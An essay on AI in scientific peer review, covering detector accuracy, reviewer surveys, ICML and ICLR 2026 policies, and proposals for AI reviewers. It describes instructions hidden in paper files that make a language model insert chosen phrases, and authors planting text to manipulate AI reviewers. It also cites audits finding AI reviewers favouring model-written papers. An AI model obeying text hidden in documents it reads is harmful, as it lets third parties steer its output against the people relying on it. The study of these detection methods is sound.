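| Detector | AUC, no polished reviews | AUC, polished reviews included | Caught at one false accusation per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.699 | 0.513 or less | 2.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.751 | 0.513 or less | 0.8% |
| TF Model | 0.926 | 0.674 | 36.9% |
| RADAR | 0.965 | 0.966 | 15.3% |
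| Anchor | 0.979 | 0.980 | 54.1% |
| Sem-Detect | 0.999 | 0.990 | 76.0% |

Several general-purpose detectors did no better than guessing once polished reviews were included. The last column matters most to a conference, because a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag 750 out of 75,000 human reviews. EditLens caught 60.6% at the strict setting.

Sem-Detect, built by Duarte and colleagues, examines a review's content as well as its style. It splits the review into separate claims and compares each with the claims in three AI reviews of the same paper. Because models tend to raise the same points, an AI-written review should match these references closely, while a human review should not, even if it was polished by a model. In the test data, the median similarity was about 0.73 for AI reviews and 0.64 for both human and polished ones. Sem-Detect mislabelled fewer than 3.5% of polished reviews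 as AI-generated, but it labelled 35% of purely human reviews as polished.

Duarte and colleagues then ran both programs on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

| | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human review refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Fully human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows what share of these reviews AI wrote. Sem-Detect probably undercounts them, since it caught only about two thirds of AI reviews by models that were not in its training data, and reviewers at ICLR 2026 surely used some such models. But if it missed a third of AI reviews, its 5% estimate would imply a true share of at most about 8%. It would have to miss four in five to match the 24% from EditLens. Some of the reviews behind the 21% therefore probably express human judgements in text written by a model. Duarte and colleagues call their program's caution desirable because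 a false accusation does more harm than a missed case. This is a good reason to prefer it for punishing people, but not for estimating how common AI reviews are.

The two programs' results differ less on whether a model was involved at all. If Sem-Detect correctly identifies only 64% of purely human reviews, the 34% it labels as purely human implies a true share of around half, not far from EditLens's 44%.

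Two further checks on the 21% figure are weak. Baumann and colleagues took 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-written, and EditLens labelled 86.2% of them fully AI-generated and 3.4% fully human. But the accusations aren't proof, and authors could have looked up the classifier's results before making them, because Emi had put the results for every review online. Emi argues that scores rose with the amount of AI in a review, which would not happen if reviewers used models only for wording, but lenient reviewers may use models more.

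Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, examined 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and found that reviews had become longer and more fluent since language models appeared. Reviews also contained more summary and more comment on surface clarity, and less on originality and on whether others could replicate the work. These differences were larger in the reviews that Wu and colleagues classed as AI-assisted. Their labels on single reviews are rough, because they adapted a method from Liang and colleagues that works best on large collections.

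### What reviewers admit

Surveys can capture uses of AI that leave no trace in a review's text, such as asking a model to explain a proof. But they count people, so a reviewer who once fixed their grammar with ChatGPT counts the same as one who has a model write every review.

The largest figure comes from the publisher Frontiers, which surveyed 1,645 active researchers in May and June 2025. Its report, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), found that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. *Nature*'s news report on the survey, which Shen and Wang cite, added that reviewers often do so against guidance. *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), from NISO, a standards body for publishers and libraries, puts use at 77% in China, 65% in Africa, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America, and at 61% among early-career researchers. Frontiers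 wants reviewers to use AI more, and researchers who share that interest may have been more likely to respond.

A survey of physicists found less use and asked more precisely what people did. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports that 113 of 348 respondents (32%) had used AI in reviewing. They could choose several answers:

| Use of AI in reviewing | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Improving the flow and grammar of a finished review | 73 |
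| Digesting or summarising the article | 46 |
| Translating a review into English | 30 |
| Turning a short review or bullet points into a longer one | 15 |
| Having AI write a review from part of the article | 6 |
| Having AI write a review from the full article | 6 |

At most 12 people, or 3% of respondents, had asked a model for a review. 57% said they would be unhappy to receive such a review of their own paper, and 42% believed they could recognise one. The 3% is probably too low, because people are less likely to admit to uses that most publishers forbid than to grammar checks. All these figures are uncertain because IOP Publishing wrote to 30,570 researchers and only about one in 90 replied. Its figure of 32% is well above the 12% that the publisher Wiley found in 2024. IOP Publishing attributes the difference either to the habits of physical scientists or to a year of rapid adoption.

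### Two policies at ICML 2026

ICML banned reviewers from any use of language models in 2025. Its organisers then surveyed past reviewers twice before the 2026 conference (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). In the second survey, which 74 of 500 people answered, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred to allow some use. Around 40% said that a ban on AI help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing. The samples were small, but no single rule would suit everyone, so ICML adopted two policies.

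Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, except those built into search engines or spelling checkers. Policy B allowed limited help in understanding papers and polishing reviews, but reviewers could not ask a model even for a summary. They could only use models whose providers do not train on users' data and limit how long they keep it.

ICML sent papers whose authors required Policy A only to reviewers under Policy A, while papers that allowed Policy B could go to reviewers under either policy. It assigned Policy A to every reviewer who preferred it, and to some who leaned towards Policy B but had said that either was acceptable.

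Agarwal and colleagues saw that Policy B would make enforcement harder. If reviewers may polish their text with a model, a classifier that detects model-like wording doesn't prove that they broke the rules. Agarwal and colleagues also conceded that some rules, such as the one about data retention, were not realistically enforceable.

### Two phrases from 170,000

For Policy A, ICML used a method that Rao and colleagues had devised to avoid the problems of classifiers. A test based on style will repeatedly flag anyone who happens to write like a model. Human style also changes over time, so old reviews are a poor benchmark, and a small error rate produces many false accusations over tens of thousands of reviews. In Rao and colleagues' method, the organisers choose a phrase at random and hide an instruction in the paper's file telling a model to include it. The chance of a false match then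 depends on the random choice of phrase, not on how anybody writes. Rao and colleagues tested the method on more than ten thousand reviews and found no false positives.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how ICML applied it. The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper and hid in the file an instruction to use both. The number of possible pairs is

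$$\binom{170{,}000}{2} = \frac{170{,}000 \times 169{,}999}{2} \approx 14.4 \text{ billion}$$

so the chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. A review can contain more than one pair by accident. If a person's review happened to include ten phrases from the list, it would contain 45 pairs, and the chance that the organisers had drawn one of them would be 45 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 320 million. Over 40,000 such reviews the chance of even one false match would be about one in 8,000. The ten phrases and the 40,000 reviews are only illustrations, but the result is close to the organisers' own figure of 0.0001 for all Policy A reviews together. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer was merely reporting the hidden text.

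In March 2026 the organisers announced what they had found:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Policy A reviews with both phrases | 795 |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Of these, reciprocal reviewers for a paper still under review | 398 |
| Papers desk-rejected | 497 (about 2% of submissions) |
| Reviewers flagged in more than half of their reviews | 51 |

ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed the 51 reviewers from the reviewer pool and deleted all of their reviews. An early version of the announcement linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected this on 26 March.

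The method has almost no false positives but many false negatives. In tests shortly before the deadline, most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The method also works only when a reviewer gives the file to a model and pastes the answer into the review. Agarwal and colleagues write that it "may only catch some of the most egregious and careless uses."

### Why 21% and 1% do not conflict

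The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at ICML 2026, and people often set this beside the 21% at ICLR 2026. The two figures measure different things:

| | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Wording that looks wholly machine-written | Two hidden phrases in the review |
| Whose reviews could count | Everyone's | Only those of reviewers under Policy A |
| Rule for these reviewers | AI use allowed if disclosed | No AI use |
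| Share of | All reviews | All reviews, including those under Policy B |
| Main error | Includes polished human reviews | Misses most kinds of use |

Counting only Policy A reviews would raise ICML's figure to 2% if they made up half the total, and to 2.5% after allowing for models that ignored the instruction one time in five. The rest of the gap comes from differences in which reviewers were counted and how they used models. ICML's figure covers reviewers who had agreed to a ban and knew they could be punished, while ICLR's covers everyone at a conference that allowed disclosed use. Many more reviewers probably edit a model's answer than paste it in unchanged.

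In Kim, Deng and colleagues' survey, 22.5% of reviewers under Policy A admitted to using a model, which gives a rough idea of what the marks missed. The 1% is therefore best read as a minimum for one kind of misconduct, and it is a poor measure of how much reviewers use AI.

### How ICLR responded

ICLR's 2026 rules required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and made them responsible for the result. The day after Emi published the 21% figure, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to decide which reviews deserved a closer look. It would punish a reviewer only if an area chair found concrete faults, such as false claims or invented references, and the punishment could include desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers.

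ICLR's program chairs ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely machine-written. Area chairs treated this as one sign of a poor review, much as they would treat a very short one. ICLR said that detectors are far from perfect and that it did not want to penalise reviewers who made sound judgements but used a model to write them up. Its retrospective does not report how many reviews both detectors flagged or how many reviewers lost a paper. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms if they make different mistakes, but both may mistake a polished review for a generated one.

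ICML punished reviewers for using a model, even if the review was good, which it could do because they had agreed not to use one. ICLR instead punished bad reviews, whether or not a model wrote them. ICLR's approach is fairer to a careful reviewer who used a model, but it requires area chairs to judge each case, and a fluent review with no obvious falsehood will usually pass.

For 2027, ICLR asks reviewers for more evidence. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who generates or edits part of a review with a model to also submit their own unaided assessment and their prompts. Authors do not see this material, but senior area chairs can compare it with the final review, and a large mismatch counts as misrepresentation. If reviewers comply, this would show whether the judgement came first from a person, which is the question classifiers handle worst. Gusev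 found, however, that reviews of the same paper overlapped more in 2027 than in 2026, so the rule has probably not stopped reviewers from taking their points from models.

### Objections to hidden marks

NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in its papers to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots, and some reviewers noticed. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports their complaints. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objects that setting a trap presumes bad faith and that a healthy culture doesn't come from "treating your reviewers as suspects." Sara Atito of the University of Surrey thinks the hidden instructions may catch some bad reviews without addressing the larger problems of peer review, and that reviewers get too much of the blame.

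Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-author of the method, replies that the marks are feasible and that researchers gave the scheme "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews. He is describing the reactions that reached him, though the ICML survey does suggest that a large minority wanted a strict ban. The objection about trust is harder to answer with numbers, but venues already screen authors for plagiarism without much complaint, and authors have at least as much reason as reviewers to expect good faith.

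Auer also describes how the hidden text can harm authors. He rejected the first paper in which he saw it, believing that its authors had added it to win a good review, and withdrew the objection only after finding the same thing in a second paper. A reviewer with less patience, or only one marked paper, might never have noticed the mistake. The NeurIPS organisers say they answer every reviewer who reports the text and tell them not to penalise the paper, but this protects authors only if the reviewer writes in. The organisers decline to discuss the marks in detail because that would make the marks less effective.

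ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors to insert text to manipulate a model, and an author who does so can lose every paper, even if the co-authors knew nothing. Such text is meant to change the verdict, whereas the organisers' hidden instruction only plants a phrase. But the organisers marked every paper, including those whose reviewers were allowed to give the file to a model, so the hidden text could also disturb answers that reviewers had obtained within the rules.

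### Rejecting papers for a reviewer's conduct

ICML penalised reviewers by rejecting papers, which also affected co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. Its rules allow the rejection of every paper a reviewer co-authored, whatever its merit, if the reviewer neglects their duties, including by breaching the AI policy. In practice, the organisers rejected only papers for which the flagged person was the designated reciprocal reviewer. The other 108 flagged reviewers had their flagged reviews removed but no papers rejected as a penalty, so the consequences of the same act differed greatly depending on whether the reviewer had been named for a submission.

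Agarwal and colleagues defend the rejections by arguing that every flagged reviewer had agreed not to use a language model, that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A, and that peer review depends on people keeping such promises. They add that some of the flagged reviewers wrote to admit the breach and accept the outcome. ARR's penalty for highly irresponsible reviewers also applies to their co-authors.

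Consent is a better answer to the reviewer's complaint than to the co-author's, because a team that names one of its members as reciprocal reviewer accepts some of the risk but cannot watch how that person writes confidential reviews. The penalty was also the same for one pasted review as for several, and the organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A lighter penalty, such as removing the reviewer from the pool, would have spared the co-authors, but it would hardly punish someone who did not want to review.

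The rejections also caused problems for other people. Area chairs had to replace deleted reviews partway through the process, and some rejected papers had already received a full set of reviews. The organisers expected some reviewers whose own papers had been rejected to stop responding.

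## Accountability, confidentiality and proposals for dividing the work

ICML could punish reviewers for using a language model because they had promised not to. A model cannot make such a promise or have a paper rejected for breaking it, so a person has to answer for an AI review that turns out to be wrong. Choosing that person is partly a question of values, which data on detection rates cannot settle. Other concerns, such as how AI reviews affect reviewers' skills, depend on facts that researchers could measure but mostly haven't.

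### Who answers for a wrong review

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and originality. The same reasoning applies to reviews. In an interview that Stanford (2026) published in March, James Zou, who helped run ICLR's feedback trial, called for a clear chain of responsibility in which humans make the final decisions.

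Answering for a review means explaining a criticism when the authors challenge it, correcting it if it is wrong, and facing some consequence for carelessness. Human reviewers do less of this than the accountability objection to automated review implies. Most are anonymous to the authors, and some at NeurIPS raised a score just to end an argument. A venue that replaced such a reviewer with a model might lose little accountability, provided that an editor answered for the decision, as IEEE's editors-in-chief already do. A venue that runs the model can also rerun a review, which is impossible with a human reviewer. It can keep the prompt, the model version and the output, and check whether a mistake in one review recurs in the model's reviews of other papers.

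An editor's signature protects authors only if the editor could have noticed the mistake. *Should a language model review your paper?* (2026), a blog post, argues that supervision is easier to promise than to enforce. The likely failure is that an overloaded reviewer lets a model draft the review and then skims it, which no editor can see. Editors are short of time too. Spending one hour checking each of AAAI's 22,977 AI reviews would take more than eleven years of full-time work. A committee of 28,000 could share that work at less than an hour each, but a venue that used AI reviews to shrink its committee would lose the people who could do the checking.

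Some criticisms are also much easier to check than others. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sorted ten common review criteria by whether anyone can establish the truth when the venue makes its decision. They put only the completeness of reporting in the most reliable group. For five criteria, including soundness and reproducibility, reviewers have some of the evidence they need. For the other four, which are novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue, they have no reliable standard.

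An editor can confirm that an abstract contradicts a table and sign for that criticism, whether a person or a model made it. An editor has nothing to check a claim that a paper is unimportant against, so a signature on that claim is only as reliable as the editor's own reading of the paper. Wang, Spinde and colleagues propose keeping a record of reviews that strongly affected a decision and later proved poorly supported. Such a record would work for both human and model reviewers and, unlike a signature, would give a venue an error rate.

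### When the venue runs the model

ICMJE treats a submitted manuscript as the authors' privileged communication, so editors and reviewers should not upload it to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree. Such an upload breaks confidentiality even if the text never leaks. Under the same principle, the publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the wording and structure of a report they wrote themselves but does not let them share the manuscript with it, as Panda (2026) explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*.

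Publishers can look hypocritical when they forbid reviewers to upload papers to AI tools while testing such tools themselves. In *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025), Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the nonprofit publisher PLOS, argues that a journal can run a tool in an environment it controls and keep manuscripts out of training data, but cannot control what a reviewer does with a chatbot. Meg Patterson, a public health researcher, makes a similar argument in Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), and adds that authors would consent to the AI review.

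Hoch lists four risks of AI use by editors and reviewers: breaches of confidentiality, less rigorous assessment, machine text passed off as a person's own, and easier manipulation by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers. A contract that forbids storing manuscripts or training models on them addresses confidentiality, but it does not make assessment more rigorous or stop reviewers from passing off a chatbot's text as their own. Manipulation may become easier when the same system assesses every paper.

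The contract therefore resolves most of the confidentiality objection, but authors have to trust the AI company to delete what it promised to delete. *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* avoids this by running models on its own computer, which limits it to models it can install. Consent can also mean little if authors who refuse have to submit elsewhere. NeurIPS and EMNLP give authors a more meaningful choice by asking them to opt in to their 2026 experiments.

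### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, predicts that AI will eventually write and review most papers, because it produces text faster than people can read. A few experiments have tested parts of this prediction.

In 2025 Stanford University and the company Together AI organised Agents4Science, the first conference that required an AI system to be the main author of each paper. Models reviewed the papers alongside human experts. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), from a team that submitted a paper to the conference, describes three AI reviewers based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each adapted with sample reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025.

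The organisers passed 79 papers on to human experts, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). The AI reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. Baumann and colleagues later found nearly the same figure for two newer models, but they used the conference's own reviewing software, so their result does not independently confirm the first. Two papers contained attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers.

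Zou told Stanford that a Nobel laureate in economics had called one of the AI-led papers "technically very well done." This is good evidence that AI-led work can be competent, but it covers only one paper, and technique is only part of what makes a paper worth publishing. Agents4Science also had no human-led papers for comparison, so it could not show whether AI reviewers favour papers written by AI.

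*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) reports a less favorable result. AI agents produced two papers on problems that other researchers had already written about, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed them. The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers is a small sample, and reviewers who had solved the problem their own way may have been strict with another approach.

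The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites audits in which AI reviewers inflated the scores of papers written by models, marked down critical statements and disclosures of risk, and rewarded confident overclaiming. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a similar penalty for cautious wording. There is evidence that AI reviewers are biased, but a system in which hardly any human checks the result is still a forecast.

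According to the survey, such a system would be fragile because a review is not an independent test when the same kind of model writes and reviews the paper. A proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) or a laboratory measurement can check a claim without relying on a model's opinion. Mathematics and experimental biology are therefore better protected than fields in which reviewers mainly weigh an argument.

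Some human reviewers have joined the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*. They decline to review a paper whose prose seems mostly AI-generated, because they cannot assume that its claims reflect the authors' judgement. They do not ask venues to reject such papers on that ground alone, and they hope venues will find a better way to establish that authors stand behind their claims. But if many reviewers joined, AI-written papers would be more likely to get AI reviewers, the outcome Kostakos predicts.

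### Reviewing skill

Junior researchers learn to read critically partly by reviewing. If a model drafts their reviews, they may never learn to find flaws themselves, and their field may later lack people who can check the models. In *Structured AI Integration as Quality Control for Peer Review*, Turner, Swiatecka-Urban and Krishnan (2026) raise the related worry that AI tools give overcommitted reviewers an excuse not to read the paper.

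Nobody appears to have measured whether reviewers who use models become worse at reviewing, so this too is a forecast. The nearest evidence, which Baumann and colleagues cite, is that people doing data labelling and programming changed what they produced after seeing a model's output. That shows influence during the task but not a lasting loss of skill. Reviewing without a model may also teach less than its defenders suppose, because reviewers seldom find out whether their criticisms were right. Someone who writes a review and then compares it with a model's list of errors gets immediate feedback.

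ICML's random assignment of AI policies offers a way to test this. A year later, the organisers could ask reviewers from both groups to review papers with planted errors without using a model. One conference may be too little exposure to show an effect, but a venue that kept the same groups for several years could find one.

### Pressure towards work that models favour

Even an AI tool that only advises can change what researchers do, according to *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), a blog post. In many studies, it is good practice to preregister, which means publishing the analysis plan in advance, and to test how far the results depend on analytical choices. Once software reports these checks for every paper, authors have a reason to pass them and to neglect theory or exploratory work that earns no credit.

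The models' training could add to this pressure. Wang, Spinde and colleagues point out that models trained on past reviews learn earlier reviewers' preferences and inconsistent standards, because nobody has verified which judgements were right. Verma adds that companies then tune models to paid annotators' preferences and to the companies' own priorities.

Human reviewers exert the same kind of pressure. King and Worthington list resistance to unorthodox findings as a known fault of human review, and failure to reward novelty as a reported fault of AI. Baumann and colleagues reply that a shared model, unlike a varied group of people, repeats the same errors wherever it is used.

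A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a venue rejects a sound but unusual paper with probability $q$, and the authors try $k$ venues. If the venues judge independently, the chance that all of them reject it is

$$P_{\text{independent}} = q^k$$

If every venue relies on one model whose verdict never changes, the chance stays at $q$ however often the authors submit. If independent human committees each rejected such papers 70% of the time, about 34% would remain unpublished after three attempts ($0.7^3$). If the model rejected only half of them, that half would never be published. The model would therefore keep more unusual work out of print, even though it would be fairer at each venue. Reality lies between these extremes, because human committees share preferences and a model's scores vary with the prompt and from run to run.

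So far the evidence concerns how papers are written. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers to suit an AI reviewer, and the papers became more alike. Nobody has shown that researchers choose different topics because of AI reviews.

### Who would do what

King and Worthington include a proposal for journals in their paper, which Turner quotes and summarises. QIP, a conference on quantum information, allows AI help for its 2027 meeting under QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*. Patterson and Jay Maddock describe their two-tier system in an article for the *American Journal of Health Promotion*. These proposals and three others divide the work as follows:

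| Proposal | What models do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Review each paper with a public prompt, then with a private one | Authors answer the public review; reviewers take hard cases; the editor decides |
| Turner and colleagues | Apply explicit criteria and check the quality of reviews | Judge novelty, feasibility and creative leaps |
| Baumann and colleagues | Easily verified tasks, such as finding invented references | Make every judgement that bears on acceptance, until AI reviewers pass rigorous tests |
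| QIP | Assist reviewers who disclose it | Read, assess and discuss the paper, and verify any AI analysis they rely on |
| Maddock and Patterson | Review simple designs, such as one-off surveys | Review complex designs and a random sample of the simple ones |
| Kostakos | Verify an appendix of unlimited length | Judge from a 1,500-word brief whether the work is worthwhile |

### One unusual paper

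Suppose an author submits a correct theoretical paper on a question that nobody in the field has asked. It contains no experiments because the argument needs none. A model rates it as weak, citing unclear significance and missing comparisons. This is plausible because AI reviewers often judge significance poorly and ask for more comparisons than people do.

King and Worthington propose letting authors see the criticism before the editor does. Authors could run the journal's public prompt repeatedly, revise the paper, and submit the last AI review with a letter explaining why further experiments would add nothing. This also raises less of a confidentiality problem, because authors upload their own work. But revising repeatedly to get a favorable AI review may make a paper more ordinary.

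A low rating can also be useful. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and had half-seriously suggested a similar scheme, had Claude review a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Turner reports that Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and that Bloom wished he had consulted it first. If a theoretical paper is sound, its authors might reasonably refuse such requests. The decision would then depend on the editor, who also receives the review from the private prompt. If that review repeats the complaint about significance, it will look like confirmation, though it may come from the same model. The editor could call in human reviewers, but most authors who get a poor AI review will object, and an editor cannot treat them all as hard cases.

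Turner and colleagues would keep the model's opinion of a paper's significance out of the decision. The model could help the author by flagging a human reviewer who gave a low score without naming a fault that justifies it. The criteria are a risk, because a checklist written for typical papers may ask for comparisons with other methods, and an unusual paper would then fail what looks like an objective test. After King and Worthington's results, Turner wrote that this division of labour might be too conservative for feedback to authors, but he still wanted an accountable person to decide what a field should read.

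Under Baumann and colleagues' position, the venue would not produce the low rating. The paper would go to human reviewers, who are inconsistent, and to new ones at the next venue. Reviewers could still consult a model privately, as some did under ICML's ban. The position also sets no threshold for diversity or resistance to gaming, so it is unclear what would count as success. An AI reviewer could meet both conditions and still underrate unusual work. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends that journals test for this by measuring in pilots how AI support affects novel or risky papers.

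QIP requires reviewers to verify any AI analysis they rely on. This would protect the author from a false claim that a proof fails, but a reviewer cannot verify a remark about unclear significance in the same way. The policy also does not require reviewers to form a view before they consult the model, so a low rating from the model may influence how they read the paper. Reviewers must disclose AI use to the programme committee, whose members can then discount the review. But disclosure does not show that anybody read the paper carefully. The preprint-review site PREreview expects people to author all its reviews, yet *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) describes reviewers who properly declared their AI use while publishing several reviews very quickly.

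A venue can protect a reviewer's first impression by controlling who sees the AI review and when. The Alignment journal, which is still in development, plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have filed their own. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) argues that giving the report to one of two reviewers can work better than giving it to both, because both might then repeat its mistakes. Under either arrangement, at least one person would read an unusual paper without knowing that a model had reviewed it unfavourably. Gans warns that even a late report can change what reviewers investigate if they know which issues it will cover. He suggests that journals randomise who receives the report and compare how much reviewers disagree, which does not require knowing the papers' true quality.

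The other two proposals would treat the paper differently. Maddock and Patterson sort papers by study design, and theory falls outside their examples. An unusual survey would go to the AI reviewer, and a person would see it only if it was in the random sample. A 5% sample would miss 19 in 20 wrongly rejected surveys, and a sample of only published papers would miss all of them. Under Kostakos's scheme, people rather than the model would judge whether the work was worthwhile. But an unfamiliar question may need more than 1,500 words of explanation, and a model can polish a short brief as easily as a long paper.

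To address the low rating, Wang, Spinde and colleagues would have an independent evaluator check each consequential judgement for clarity and evidence before the editor could use it. A reviewer who complained about missing comparisons would have to name them and explain why the theory needed them, and an unexplained verdict of low significance would carry less weight. Venues already lack reviewers, and every such judgement would need an extra check. A model doing these checks might share the preference that produced the low rating.
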